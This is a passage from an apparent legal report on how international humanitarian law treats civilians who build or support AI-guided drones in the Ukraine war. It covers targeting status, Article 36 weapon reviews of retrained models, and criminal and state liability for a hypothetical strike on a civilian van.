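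One of the ICRC's examples directly covers the volunteer who passes on coordinates. An unarmed civilian sits in a restaurant and uses a phone to send targeting information to an attacking air force. That civilian is probably taking a direct part in hostilities. Greipl and colleagues would require a clear link between the message and the attack, such as exact coordinates for a particular target in a planned strike. A villager who answers a passing soldier's question about where the tanks went keeps her protection from attack.

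The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of cyber law by an international group of experts, goes further. It treats gathering information on enemy operations by cyber means and passing it to one's own army as a clear case of direct participation. Mačák thinks this is far too broad. He argues that it would make displaced people targets for telling their own authorities where they had seen enemy troops.

Two Ukrainian examples fall at different points on this scale. In October 2022 several people in southern Ukraine saw a Russian cruise missile, pointed their phones at it and pressed the button in an app called ePPO. Hathaway and colleagues report that the app delivers such sightings to air-defence stations within seconds, and the army shot the missile down. Those people may well have taken a direct part in hostilities, though only for a moment. Molfar, a private Ukrainian intelligence company, worked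 out the position of a Russian brigade largely from videos of its anniversary party and gave it to Ukrainian intelligence. The reported strike came a month later, which makes it much harder to say that Molfar's analysts took part in that attack.

Soldiers at a checkpoint might not make any of these distinctions. In the village of Motyzhyn, Russian troops found pictures of their tanks on Hennadiy Merchynskyi's phone and executed him. The killing was unlawful whatever he had done with the pictures, because IHL forbids the summary execution of anyone in custody.

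### How long protection is lost

The ICRC holds that a civilian loses protection from attack for as long as an act of direct participation in hostilities lasts. The act includes preparation for that specific act and travel to and from the place where it is carried out. People who work remotely don't travel, so only the act and its preparation count. Protection returns when the act ends and is lost again if the person starts another. Critics call this a "revolving door" and object that it lets people fight when it suits them. The ICRC says the rule is deliberate, because even repeated participation doesn't reliably predict what a civilian will do next.

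Broader readings extend the period to cover the first planning of an attack and sometimes the time after it. Under the US manual, people who show a pattern of taking part may also be targeted between their acts, until they stop for good. Hathaway and colleagues point out that a civilian may have no way to prove to the enemy that he has stopped. The Israeli court took a middle position, under which civilians regain protection after occasional participation but not during short rests within a chain of acts.

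The table applies both approaches to the four cases.

| Person | ICRC's reading | Broader readings |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer writing general code at home | No loss | Usually no loss; possibly months if the work is critical |
| Engineer retraining a model for a particular strike | During the work for that strike | From the first planning; also between jobs if they recur |
| Employee supporting an attack in progress | While helping with that attack | Possibly the whole period of employment |
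| Volunteer sending exact coordinates | Until the message has gone | Possibly between messages too, until the volunteer stops for good |

Greipl and colleagues say that when a cyber operation takes effect after a delay, many experts think the civilian who launched it regains protection from attack once they no longer control how it unfolds. If the same idea applies to a guidance model, an engineer who can still alter or withdraw the model before the drones take off may remain a lawful target until then. Keeping technical control could therefore lengthen the time an engineer is at risk of attack.

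### The workshop and the people inside it

Even if none of the people inside may be targeted, a workshop that assembles attack drones would normally be a military objective under Article 52(2) of the Protocol, because it contributes to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage.

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian driving an ammunition truck from a factory to a port. The enemy may destroy the truck but may not target the driver, so it has to weigh his probable death against the military advantage. The same must hold for civilians working in a workshop. This rule may protect them little, since a programmer who has never taken a direct part in hostilities can still die in a lawful attack on a workshop she is visiting.

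A flat where someone only writes code is harder to justify as a target than one full of 3D printers and half-built drones. If the company keeps copies of the code elsewhere, destroying one laptop gains the enemy very little.

Greipl and colleagues observe that digital networks can often reroute traffic at once, so an attacker may struggle to show that destroying one server or data centre would bring a definite advantage. A server that runs the only live copy of a target map could be a military objective, but it might not be if four other sites mirrored it. A company that spreads its data across several sites weakens the legal case for bombing any one of them, though it may also bring more places under suspicion.

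When makers work in residential buildings, both sides have duties. Even after verifying the target, the attacker must not go ahead if it could gain a similar advantage with less harm to civilians. Article 58 requires the defending state, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, move civilians away from them, and take other precautions to protect the people under its control. The article contains no exemption for small or unpaid workshops.

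This is hard to reconcile with the military case for scattering production among many small workshops. Dispersal protects the supply of drones partly by placing production among people who have not agreed to the risk and may not know of it. Ukraine has some leeway because the duty extends only to what is "feasible", and a country under constant missile attack cannot relocate every workshop. It could still keep explosives out of apartment blocks and help makers find other premises. Even if Ukraine did less than was feasible, Russia would still have to count harm to the neighbours when judging whether an attack was proportionate.

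Greipl and colleagues recommend that companies keep military customers' systems separate from civilian ones in data centres. They concede that this is expensive and sometimes technically impossible. They leave open whether the duty to take precautions obliges a state to require it.

### Enlistment and other statuses

A programmer who joins the army is a lawful target whether she is working or asleep, because an enemy may attack members of the armed forces whatever their job. She also gains the right to fight. If Russia captures her, she is a prisoner of war, and its courts may not punish her for lawful acts of war. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities have no such immunity. IHL does not forbid them to take part, and doing so is not in itself a war crime, but the enemy can prosecute them under its own criminal law.

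The volunteers who built Avengers did not become combatants merely because the Ministry of Defence took over the system. The ICRC regards contractors and civilian employees as civilians unless the state has incorporated them into its forces, either formally or by giving them a continuous combat function. A company engineer who spent every day helping a brigade choose and hit targets, under its command, might lose civilian status without formally enlisting.

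Some civilians have formal permission to accompany the armed forces. An army could give this status to technicians from a drone company who live with a unit and repair its equipment. They remain civilians, so an enemy may not target them unless they take a direct part in hostilities, but they receive prisoner-of-war status if captured. They are also more likely to die in an attack on the soldiers around them.

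Volunteer groups can gain combatant status without joining the regular army if they fight on the state's behalf. For prisoner-of-war status, their members must have a responsible commander, wear a recognisable sign, carry their arms openly and obey the laws of war. Greipl and colleagues doubt that online-only groups will usually have a disciplinary system that meets the requirement for responsible command. A team that only solders drones does not fight, so these conditions hardly matter for it.

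Under the old levée en masse exception, inhabitants of unoccupied territory who spontaneously take up arms as an invader approaches, without time to organise, count as combatants if they carry their weapons openly and respect the laws of war. Some Ukrainians who picked up rifles in February 2022 may have qualified. Members of a drone workshop in the fifth year of the war do not, because they have had plenty of time to join a unit and are making weapons rather than taking up arms. Mačák notes that there have been virtually no levées en masse in modern conflicts.

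### Should states keep civilians away from the fighting?

Greipl and colleagues published their study in November 2025 as a joint project of the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a centre for research on IHL and human rights. They consulted outside experts but speak only for the two institutions. The study covers cyber operations and other digital work, though they consider the legal questions relevant to other kinds of civilian involvement. They mainly advise states to avoid, where feasible, involving civilians in activities close to the fighting. If a state does involve civilians, they say it should enlist them, or at least explain the risks. They also want technology companies to train their staff in IHL.

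Mačák, a legal adviser at the ICRC who was writing in his own name, makes the fullest argument for this advice. When a state invites its population to send in targets or hack the enemy, enemy soldiers begin to suspect everyone with a phone, which endangers people who have done neither. He also finds legal obstacles in the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, the duty to protect them from the effects of military operations, and the right to life. He argues that the state owes these duties to civilians when it encourages them to take a direct part, even if the duties no longer cover them once they do. He concedes that no rule bans the practice outright, and he compares its milder forms to asking for volunteer firefighters, which is acceptable if the state tells them the truth about the danger.

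States must do everything feasible to keep children under 15 from participating directly in hostilities, and the ICRC recommends an age limit of 18. The duty did not bar the 15-year-old in Ternopil from leading a drone-building team, because building drones is indirect participation and he was not under 15. A phone app for reporting targets could easily draw in younger children, so Mačák suggests age restrictions.

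Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, who summarised the 2025 study for the ICRC's blog, expect civilian involvement to grow as governments return to "total defence", plans to mobilise the whole of society. A small country with such a plan can reasonably argue that its regular army alone may not be able to defend it against a large invader, and that occupation would endanger civilians too. Even Hathaway and colleagues, who want tighter rules, call mass digital help a godsend for a state in Ukraine's position. The duties Mačák relies on also mostly require only what is feasible, and a state fighting for survival will judge that differently from one at peace.

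The two sides disagree mainly about people who send coordinates or support attacks as they happen, and less about weapons makers. Mačák wants states to prefer work that only builds up military capacity, because the people who do it keep their protection from attack. Writing general guidance code is work of that kind, so his argument gives Ukraine no reason to stop using volunteer programmers for it.

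Enlistment makes sense for volunteers who regularly send in targets, but not for everyone else. These volunteers already lose protection from attack often and could go to prison if captured, so military status offers them something in return for the added risk. A programmer who never takes a direct part in hostilities is fully protected, and enlisting would make that programmer a lawful target at all times. It therefore makes more sense to enlist people by task than to enlist a whole company.

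### Iran's threats against technology firms in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and on 1 March Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. On 31 March Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps named 18 American technology companies as legitimate targets, including Microsoft, Google, Intel, Tesla and Palantir. It accused them of helping to design and track assassinations, told their employees to leave at once, and warned everyone within a kilometre to seek safety. This account comes from Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog.

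The law applies to particular objects and acts, so a list of companies cannot settle who or what may be attacked. To justify striking the data centres, Iran would have to show that each site was contributing to military action when the drones hit it, and that disabling it would bring a definite military advantage even if Amazon could move the work elsewhere. The second condition could be hard to meet, because cloud companies spread data across many sites for commercial reasons. A data centre that served both an army and local hospitals or banks could still be a military objective, but the attacker would have to weigh the civilian harm. The warning to residents may have saved lives, but it could not make a civilian office a lawful target.

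Employees need a separate analysis. Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, a doctoral candidate at Newcastle University, attempts one for Palantir's staff in the Völkerrechtsblog article. The American military uses the company's Maven system to search large amounts of data for possible targets and, according to press reports based on unnamed sources, did so in the Iran war. Palantir replies that people still choose and approve the targets. This answers the charge that software decides whom to kill, but it does not settle whether the staff may be attacked, because a person who identifies a target for others to strike can also be taking a direct part in hostilities.

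Keskin Kalyon concludes that most of Palantir's employees keep their protection from attack, including human resources staff and engineers who work on its general AI infrastructure. She argues that those who help operate the targeting systems in the campaign against Iran lose it, but only while doing so. In her view, such an engineer can be taking a direct part in hostilities without knowing which strikes will follow from the work, because the campaign itself can count as the specific operation.

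This last step seems too broad. The bomb loaders in the ICRC's example need not know the target, but they are preparing a particular attack. The ICRC's guidance expressly excludes preparation for a general campaign of unspecified operations, and an air campaign can last for months and include thousands of strikes. If the whole campaign counted as one operation, an engineer could lose protection for almost as long as under the American approach. Keskin Kalyon's conclusion is much easier to defend when an engineer processes live intelligence for a strike that a crew is about to carry out.

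Iran would also find it very hard to tell these people apart. They may share a building with colleagues who work on hospital software, and their job titles may reveal little. The presumption in favour of civilians exists for this situation, and an attacker who knows only who employs a person has not overcome it.

Greipl and colleagues stress that even if someone in a country outside the war loses protection under IHL, any attack there must also comply with the UN Charter's strict limits on the use of force. For example, British firms can train their models on Ukrainian combat footage. One of their engineers might conceivably meet all three tests by preparing a model for a particular strike, but that would not by itself entitle Russia to attack her in Britain.

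## Legal analysis of who must review the weapon and who answers for its errors

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to conduct a legal review of a new weapon before using it. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances" (ICRC, *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*). Because the test includes "some" circumstances, a reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians reliably at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less reliably in other conditions. A reviewer could approve it for use only in those favourable conditions.

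The duty binds both Ukraine and Russia. The Protocol came into force for Ukraine on 25 July 1990, according to the official Ukrainian text, *Додатковий протокол до Женевських конвенцій від 12 серпня 1949 року* (1977). Russia is also a party, according to *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023), an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point. Many states seem to neglect the duty. The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The actual number may be higher, because states usually keep their reviews secret.

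Article 36 doesn't say who must carry out the review. Buchan thinks a committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander could do it, provided they have the legal expertise. Based on the treaty's negotiating history, the Lieber Institute article takes the stricter view that a national authority such as a defence ministry must decide. Under either view, the state can't simply accept the maker's word that a weapon is lawful, or rely on another state's review.

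The duty also extends beyond weapons in the ordinary sense. A "means of warfare" includes equipment that directly affects an army's ability to attack, and Buchan counts programs that suggest targets, even when people make the final decision. Avengers, the ministry's object recognition system, would probably qualify, as would Delta when commanders use it to choose targets. The state has the same duty however a weapon arrives, including when a charity gives a drone to a brigade.

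Legal review was designed around a finished product. The maker completes a weapon, the ministry's lawyers study its specifications and test results, and the ministry buys it if they approve. *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), by Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja for the Lieber Institute, explains why AI fits this sequence badly. Buying AI is often more like buying a service than goods, because the supplier keeps changing it. Reviewers must foresee how a model will behave, but often nobody can explain how it reaches its results. The supplier may also hold most of the performance data, which contracts or trade secrets can stop it from sharing.

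### Do Ukraine's admission rules require a review?

Ukraine was still drafting a standing review system in 2024, when its Ministry of Defence said in a voluntary report on IHL that it expected to adopt one before the end of the year. A commission of a lawyer, a doctor and a weapons specialist would check each weapon against the treaties that ban or restrict particular arms, and then against the general principles of IHL. The plan doesn't mention a software specialist, and without one the commission would struggle to assess a guidance model.

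In the meantime, the ministry's lawyers reviewed weapons case by case. They approved three explosive devices for use against infantry, the PVP-50, PVP-100 and PVP-200, as long as soldiers detonate them remotely and nobody can fit a detonator that the victim sets off. With such a detonator, the devices would come under the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The approval therefore depends on the detonator, and a drone's approval could similarly depend on its software. But an inspector can't see a retrained model the way they can see a detonator.

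Codification, the procedure that gives a product its supply code, is mainly a check on documents and performance. Under the ministry's guide, *Codification of military equipment samples*, manufacturers submit a description, a test programme, a test report, draft technical specifications and confirmation that design documents exist. Officials then go through six steps, from registering the papers to assigning the code, none of which is a legal review.

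If a maker improves the performance of a product already in series production, or changes its operating conditions, it must run new tests, which the guide calls type tests. The maker writes the test programme and appoints the commission that carries it out. A military representative approves the programme, selects the samples, takes part in the tests and approves the results. A firm that extends its module's lock-on range would presumably have to prove the new range, but it wouldn't have to show how often the module confuses a van with an army lorry unless the specifications included that figure.

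Since April 2026 the ministry has also been able to buy products without a supply code and send them to units for combat testing. Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a law firm's summary of the rules, says a report then assesses whether the product performed as declared and solved the unit's problem, and whether the army should adopt it. The summary mentions no legal review. It also says that during codification officials may not demand documents from a company beyond those the rules list. An official might therefore have no right to demand a model's false alarm rate at that stage.

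On this evidence, Ukraine's admission rules do not require a legal review, though the Protocol does. The ministry's lawyers can still carry one out separately, as they did for the explosive devices. That would satisfy Article 36, because it prescribes no particular procedure. But the review must come before the weapon enters service, and a review after combat testing would be too late to prevent unlawful killings during the tests.

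### A model retrained overnight

A maker might retrain a guidance model overnight after the ministry has properly reviewed it. US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough discuss such a case in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, which came out of a May 2025 symposium of lawyers and technical experts. In their example, an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognise them as tanks, and the army updates the software. Such an update may have to reach the front within hours to be useful.

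A modified weapon needs a new review only if the change is large enough, and lawyers disagree about how large. Buchan's test is whether the change is material. Making an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel would not be material, but turning software that defends a network into software that attacks the enemy's network would be. The test in *Field-Modified Weapons* is whether the weapon's mission, purpose or performance has changed. Australia's defence department wants autonomous weapons reviewed throughout their service life, which Buchan thinks Article 36 doesn't require.

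The tyre update is hard to classify under these tests. The weapon is still meant to attack tanks, but a model that has learned to associate piles of tyres with tanks might also pick out a tractor carrying tyres. Retraining can also make a neural network worse at something it used to do well, because it adjusts the same internal settings that produced the earlier results. The update could therefore change which civilians are at risk, which seems a good reason to treat it as material until someone has tested the new version on civilian vehicles.

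The US Army has a single central office for these reviews. If soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, its approval lapses and the office must review it again. McKee and Colclough think this office can't keep up with changes at the front and propose three remedies. They say little about the risks, so those in the following paragraphs are this report's inferences.

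One proposal would let lawyers attached to fighting units do a preliminary review, with final approval moving up the legal chain as the weapon matures. Michael Meier makes a similar case in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), though he wants the central reviewers to help so that decisions stay consistent. The unit's lawyer would know how soldiers use the drone, but probably couldn't examine a neural network or reach the people who trained it. She would also be working with a commander who wants the update that night. Lawyers in two brigades could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same software.

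McKee and Colclough also suggest that headquarters could review the basic system and leave modifications to the regional command and its lawyers. The army would define more precisely which changes are substantial. This would be faster and still leave the decision with fairly senior people. But twenty minor updates, none of which needs a new review, could add up to a model very different from the one headquarters approved.

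The last proposal keeps reviews in the central office but adds a board that can move urgent cases to the front of the queue, with AI helping to screen them. Decisions would be more consistent, but everyone would still depend on one office. The AI could also class a dangerous update as routine, keeping it from the lawyers who might have stopped it.

The second approach would probably be the most useful for Ukraine, with one addition. The ministry could set aside a sample of its labelled combat footage that includes civilian vans, ambulances and tractors, keep it from the companies, and test every update on it before release. A lawyer would then review any update that made more mistakes about civilian objects than the previous version. The test could take minutes, and it would help identify the updates that need a legal review, though it wouldn't count as one itself.

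The ICRC took up the same problem at a meeting of experts in Kyiv on 15 April 2026, which covered legal review when weapons development, purchasing, deployment and modification are decentralised. Legal advisers, military practitioners and technical experts discussed how to keep reviews effective for systems that people update continuously, and how the arrival of new kinds of makers affects reviews. Dustin Lewis, research director of HLS PILAC, Harvard Law School's programme on law and armed conflict, who took part, argued that people must still carry out the duties of IHL when they use AI, and must understand enough to make the decisions themselves. This account comes from the programme's short note, which does not report any conclusions that the participants agreed on.

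### What the 2025 guidelines ask

Ukraine's armed forces have had their own guidelines on unmanned systems since 2025, available as *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* from Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. The guidelines are advice and don't create new law, but many of their provisions restate binding rules.

Planners should define the military objective and, where feasible, confirm it from two independent sources. They should check for protected buildings nearby and weigh the expected harm to civilians. Before launch, the crew checks the sensors, communications and software, and makes sure the operator keeps the final decision to strike. During the flight, the operator must identify the target again and call off the attack if there is any doubt. The checklist forbids a launch until all its points are confirmed,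 unless a superior commander authorises it.

Commanders should also organise the recording of suspected violations and protect soldiers who report them. The guidelines recommend logging the date, place, target, munitions and results of each mission, along with the legal reasons for the attack, and keeping the video and the operator's commands. They don't mention recording the software version, which an investigator would need to know if an update went wrong.

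The guidelines make a legal review under Article 36 only "recommended", and only for autonomous systems, although the treaty makes no exception for other weapons. They define autonomous systems as those that, once activated, can find, select and attack targets without further human intervention. An FPV drone whose pilot chooses the target and approves the lock may fall outside this definition, so even the recommendation might not apply to the most common form of AI terminal guidance.

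The guidelines also say that an autonomous system that loses contact should switch to a safe mode, such as returning to base or disabling itself. Terminal guidance is designed to continue the attack after contact is lost, so brigades disregard this advice every day if it covers drones that use terminal guidance. If it doesn't cover them, the guidelines give crews little advice on the final seconds of an attack.

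On liability, the guidelines name operators, commanders and other personnel who assist with violations or fail to report them, but not technology manufacturers. They do note that existing treaties and customary rules do not explicitly regulate how to divide responsibility among operators, commanders and manufacturers.

### A drone hits a civilian van

In a hypothetical case, Russian crews start hanging tyres and netting on their lorries, and a startup's guidance module keeps losing track of them. The firm retrains its model overnight, using code that a volunteer wrote, and sends the update to a brigade. The next morning, a drone pilot locks on to a military lorry on a village road. Jamming cuts the pilot's link to the drone, the software switches to a civilian van driving beside the lorry, and the drone kills the family inside.

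The Ukrainian state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations. The family would have to show that there was a violation, but not who wrote the faulty code. A civilian death is not always a violation. If the brigade had taken all feasible precautions and reasonably expected to hit only the lorry, the strike might have been lawful.

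The facts suggest at least two possible violations. The state may have failed to review the weapon, and the brigade may have failed to take feasible precautions if it first used an untested update on a road with civilian traffic. Ukraine could hardly say it had not foreseen the danger, because it warned the United Nations in a 2025 submission that hastily adding AI with flawed target identification to weapons could increase civilian casualties.

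Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the state is also responsible for what private people do if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice required effective control of the operation in which the violations took place. It found that American money, training and weapons for the contra rebels were not enough to make their violations acts of the United States. By that standard, a grant from Brave1 or a ministry contract wouldn't make a startup's programming an act of Ukraine, but a specific instruction to retrain the model for this attack might.

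None of this matters much for the van, because a soldier launched the drone and the state is responsible for her actions anyway. It would matter if an employee of the startup had been flying the drone, because a court would then have to decide whether he was acting on his own or following the brigade's orders, which would make the state responsible.

Getting compensation would be harder than establishing responsibility. The Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe created in 2023, accepts claims only for harm caused by Russia's unlawful acts, so the van's owner couldn't file one. The family would probably have to claim from the Ukrainian government or sue it, and would need military records to prove what happened.

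### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Criminal liability is personal, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires that a person meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The table lists the most likely charges. The ICC has no jurisdiction over simple neglect of duty, so a neglect charge would arise under Ukrainian law.

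| Person | Possible charge | Mental element | What the prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Attacking civilians | Intent, including awareness that they are civilians | That she chose to attack the van knowing it was civilian |
| Operator or commander | Launching a disproportionate attack | Knowledge that civilian harm would be clearly excessive | What that person expected before the launch |
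| Commander | Failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime | Knew, or should have known | A crime by a subordinate, effective control and a failure to act |
| Accepting official | Neglect of duty | Negligence | A duty to check, a breach of it and serious harm as a result |
| Company manager, engineer or volunteer | Aiding a war crime | At the ICC, the purpose of facilitating the crime; some other courts have required only knowledge | That someone committed the crime, and that the accused assisted it with the required state of mind |

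The pilot meant to hit a lorry, so a charge of intentionally attacking civilians would almost certainly fail. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. The prosecutor would have a better case if the recording showed that the pilot had locked on to the van and recognised it as civilian. The pilot would also have to explain why she attacked with the van so close to the lorry. Even without the software error, the explosion might have killed the people in the van, and she had to take that into account.

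The outcome is less clear if the pilot knew that the update sometimes jumped from one vehicle to another. In the Bemba case in 2009, ICC judges held that foreseeing a risk and accepting it does not satisfy the Statute's general rule on intent. But at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the trial judges who convicted General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo said that "wilfully" attacking civilians could include recklessness. A pilot who accepted a one-in-ten chance of hitting the wrong vehicle would probably avoid conviction under the ICC's approach, but might not under the tribunal's.

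A commander who orders an attack on civilians is liable for the order. Command responsibility also makes him liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes that he knew or should have known about, but only if a subordinate committed one. If the pilot made an honest mistake, there was no crime for her commander to prevent, though he could still be liable for his own decisions. For example, if the update had already diverted three drones into civilian cars that morning and he ordered another flight down the same road, a prosecutor might argue that he knew what would happen. The ICC would require something close to certainty. Ukraine's Criminal Code also punishes negligent performance of duties by military officials, which would be much easier to prove.

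Article 36 binds the state, not the official who admitted the module to service, and failing to review a weapon is not in itself a war crime. The Ukrainian offence of official negligence could apply if he ignored a duty and serious harm followed. But the published codification steps do not include a legal review, so he could argue that he had completed every required check. That defence would be much weaker if he had approved the module after seeing a test report showing that the model confused vans with lorries.

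The ICC can't try the startup, because it has jurisdiction only over individuals. Ukrainian courts, however, can penalise a company, and even dissolve it, if an authorised person commits a war crime in its name. A prosecutor would still have to show that such a crime took place, and training a model badly is not in itself a war crime.

The volunteer is the least likely to face charges because she may not know which firm used her code, let alone which brigade, though being unpaid does not give her immunity. Guilt does not depend on losing protection from attack, so a manager who never took a direct part in hostilities could still be guilty of aiding a war crime.

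### The Zyklon B precedent

The best-known case against suppliers is the Zyklon B trial, which a British military court held in Hamburg in March 1946. Bruno Tesch owned a company that supplied Zyklon B, a poison gas used to kill pests, including the lice that spread typhus. The SS also used it to murder people at Auschwitz. The court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. All three denied knowing about the murders.

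The legal adviser to the court told its members that they had to be sure that the SS had killed Allied nationals with the gas, that Tesch's company had supplied it, and that the accused had known its purpose. A former bookkeeper testified that he had seen a travel report in which Tesch wrote that he had suggested using the gas on people. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, who ran the company during Tesch's frequent absences, and both were executed. After the legal adviser asked whether Drosihn had been in a position to influence or prevent the deliveries, the court acquitted him.

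A startup therefore couldn't defend itself just by saying that its product had lawful uses. The acquittal also suggests that technical control could matter in court. A chief executive who can withdraw an update resembles Weinbacher more than a junior programmer does, because the programmer may have no say over who receives the update.

But the men in Hamburg were hanged because they knew about murder, and an engineer who knows that a model makes mistakes does not have that knowledge. The precedent would apply much better if a company learned that a brigade was deliberately hunting civilians and kept sending it updates. Even then, the Rome Statute might protect the company's managers, because a person is liable under it for aiding a crime only if he acts "for the purpose of facilitating" that crime. A manager who only wanted to keep a customer could argue that he had no such purpose. A national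 court that required only knowledge might still convict him.

Civil claims against weapons makers face other obstacles. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of both sets of claims because US law barred such suits over combat operations. The ruling doesn't bind Ukrainian courts, which might treat a startup differently, particularly if it had hidden a fault from the army.

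A startup that trained its model on the ministry's footage might also blame the state for the fault. If the ministry's staff had labelled civilian vans as army vehicles, the startup might have had little chance of finding the error, because the footage never leaves the ministry's system.

### Ukraine's declaration to the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) might not be able to try a Ukrainian soldier, even if the case were strong. When Ukraine joined the Rome Statute, with effect from 1 January 2025, it used Article 124, which lets a new member reject the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. Ukraine limited its declaration to war crimes allegedly committed by its own nationals. If the pilot, her commander, the official, the managers and the volunteer are all Ukrainian, the declaration on its face protects them from ICC prosecution over the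 van until the end of 2031.

The legal effect of Ukraine's Article 124 declaration is uncertain. In 2015 Ukraine accepted the Court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory from 20 February 2014, with no end date and no exception for its own citizens. Some lawyers argue that this acceptance still applies, while others think membership and the new declaration together replaced it. Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 124 allows a state to exclude its own nationals from the Court's jurisdiction but not other people on its territory.

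The declaration doesn't cover foreigners. If a British engineer had knowingly helped a brigade to murder civilians in Ukraine, the ICC could in principle try her but not her Ukrainian colleague. Ukrainian courts can still prosecute war crimes under Article 438 of the Criminal Code. Even without the declaration, such a case would go to them first, because the ICC steps in only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate or prosecute. For now, then, a Ukrainian prosecutor would probably decide whether anyone faced trial over the van.

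### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons can kill people without anyone being fairly to blame. Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of the argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that the programmer can't predict every choice of a system that learns, and may have warned the army about its limits. The commander doesn't control the choice of target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons if nobody can justly be held responsible.

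The usual reply is that states and commanders remain responsible whatever the machine does. A commander who sends out a weapon he can't predict has chosen that risk. In 2019, the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons endorsed much of this reply by adopting guiding principles under which people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. The Ukrainian guidelines likewise say that autonomy does not remove legal responsibility for complying with IHL.

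The reply is right about states, since Ukraine is responsible for its soldiers' violations whether they use a rifle or a neural network. But the reply is too broad about commanders, who are not criminally liable for every wrongful death their weapons cause. The prosecutor must still prove the necessary state of mind, and in the van case she might be unable to prove it against anyone. AI did not create this gap in criminal law, because the same thing could happen after an artillery strike based on a bad map.

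AI probably widens this gap, because the relevant knowledge is spread among several people. The startup may know that its model often confuses two kinds of vehicle, but not where the brigade will fly that day. The pilot knows the road and its traffic but may not know that the latest version has this fault. Neither knows enough to be guilty of an intentional crime, although together they had information that could have saved the family. Sparrow's argument applies less well here than to a weapon that chooses its own targets, since a person chose the lorry. It fits the Hornet better, if that drone does select and attack targets after it loses contact.

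Getting that knowledge to the people who give orders is therefore at least as important as finding someone to punish afterwards. Many governments hope to do this by making military AI "lawful by design", which means building compliance with IHL into a system from the start. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, 2026) accepts that design matters. Companies choose the training data and set the threshold at which a model classes an object as a target, and both choices affect whom a weapon may hit. But Bruun and Goussac warn that governments may come to trust suppliers too much.

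They doubt that most companies have the legal knowledge for the task. The websites and recruitment pages of the companies they name, including Anduril, Palantir, Helsing and Lockheed Martin, rarely mentioned IHL. A small startup is even less likely to employ a specialist. They also argue that no design can guarantee compliance, because soldiers may use a well-designed system in the wrong place or without understanding its limits. A model trained on open fields might be lawful to use there but dangerous in a village. IHL places its duties mainly on states, which can't hand them over to a supplier.

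Bruun and Goussac want states to be able to check suppliers' claims through independent tests, legal reviews and contracts that require companies to disclose information relevant to IHL. Of these, contracts may be the quickest for Ukraine to change. The ministry could require every update to come with a short note listing what the maker changed, which civilian objects the model still confuses with targets and where crews should not use it. A commander who ignored that note would find it much harder to say he didn't know. A company that left out a fault it knew about would break its contract, even if it committed no crime.

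Startups might object that such notes would slow them down when Russian forces can adapt within days. Listing faults the engineers already know about should take an hour or two. Finding unknown faults takes much longer, and a firm under pressure to release an update overnight may not look for them.

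## Case histories of volunteer-built tools and the authorities that took them over

The army disbanded the unit that built Delta, Ukraine's main battle management system. The Ministry of Defence later brought the software and its developers into the state. A ministry that instead buys software from a startup has to rely on a contract to learn about the software's faults.

### Volunteers in uniform

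Delta began with Aerorozvidka ("aerial reconnaissance"), a volunteer group that formed in 2014 to find targets in the Donbas with shop-bought drones. Its founders included the investment banker Volodymyr Kochetkov-Sukach and Yaroslav Honchar, who later led the group. Current Time's *Дроны, "Дельта" и другие* (2026), from Radio Free Europe's Russian-language channel, reports that the group lost all its drones to Russian jamming during the fighting for Donetsk airport.

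Even when a drone returned with useful pictures, the sighting reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time a gun could fire. Honchar described this delay to Méheut and Konovalova (2026) in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report. The group's answer was a shared digital map on which anyone with access could mark a target.

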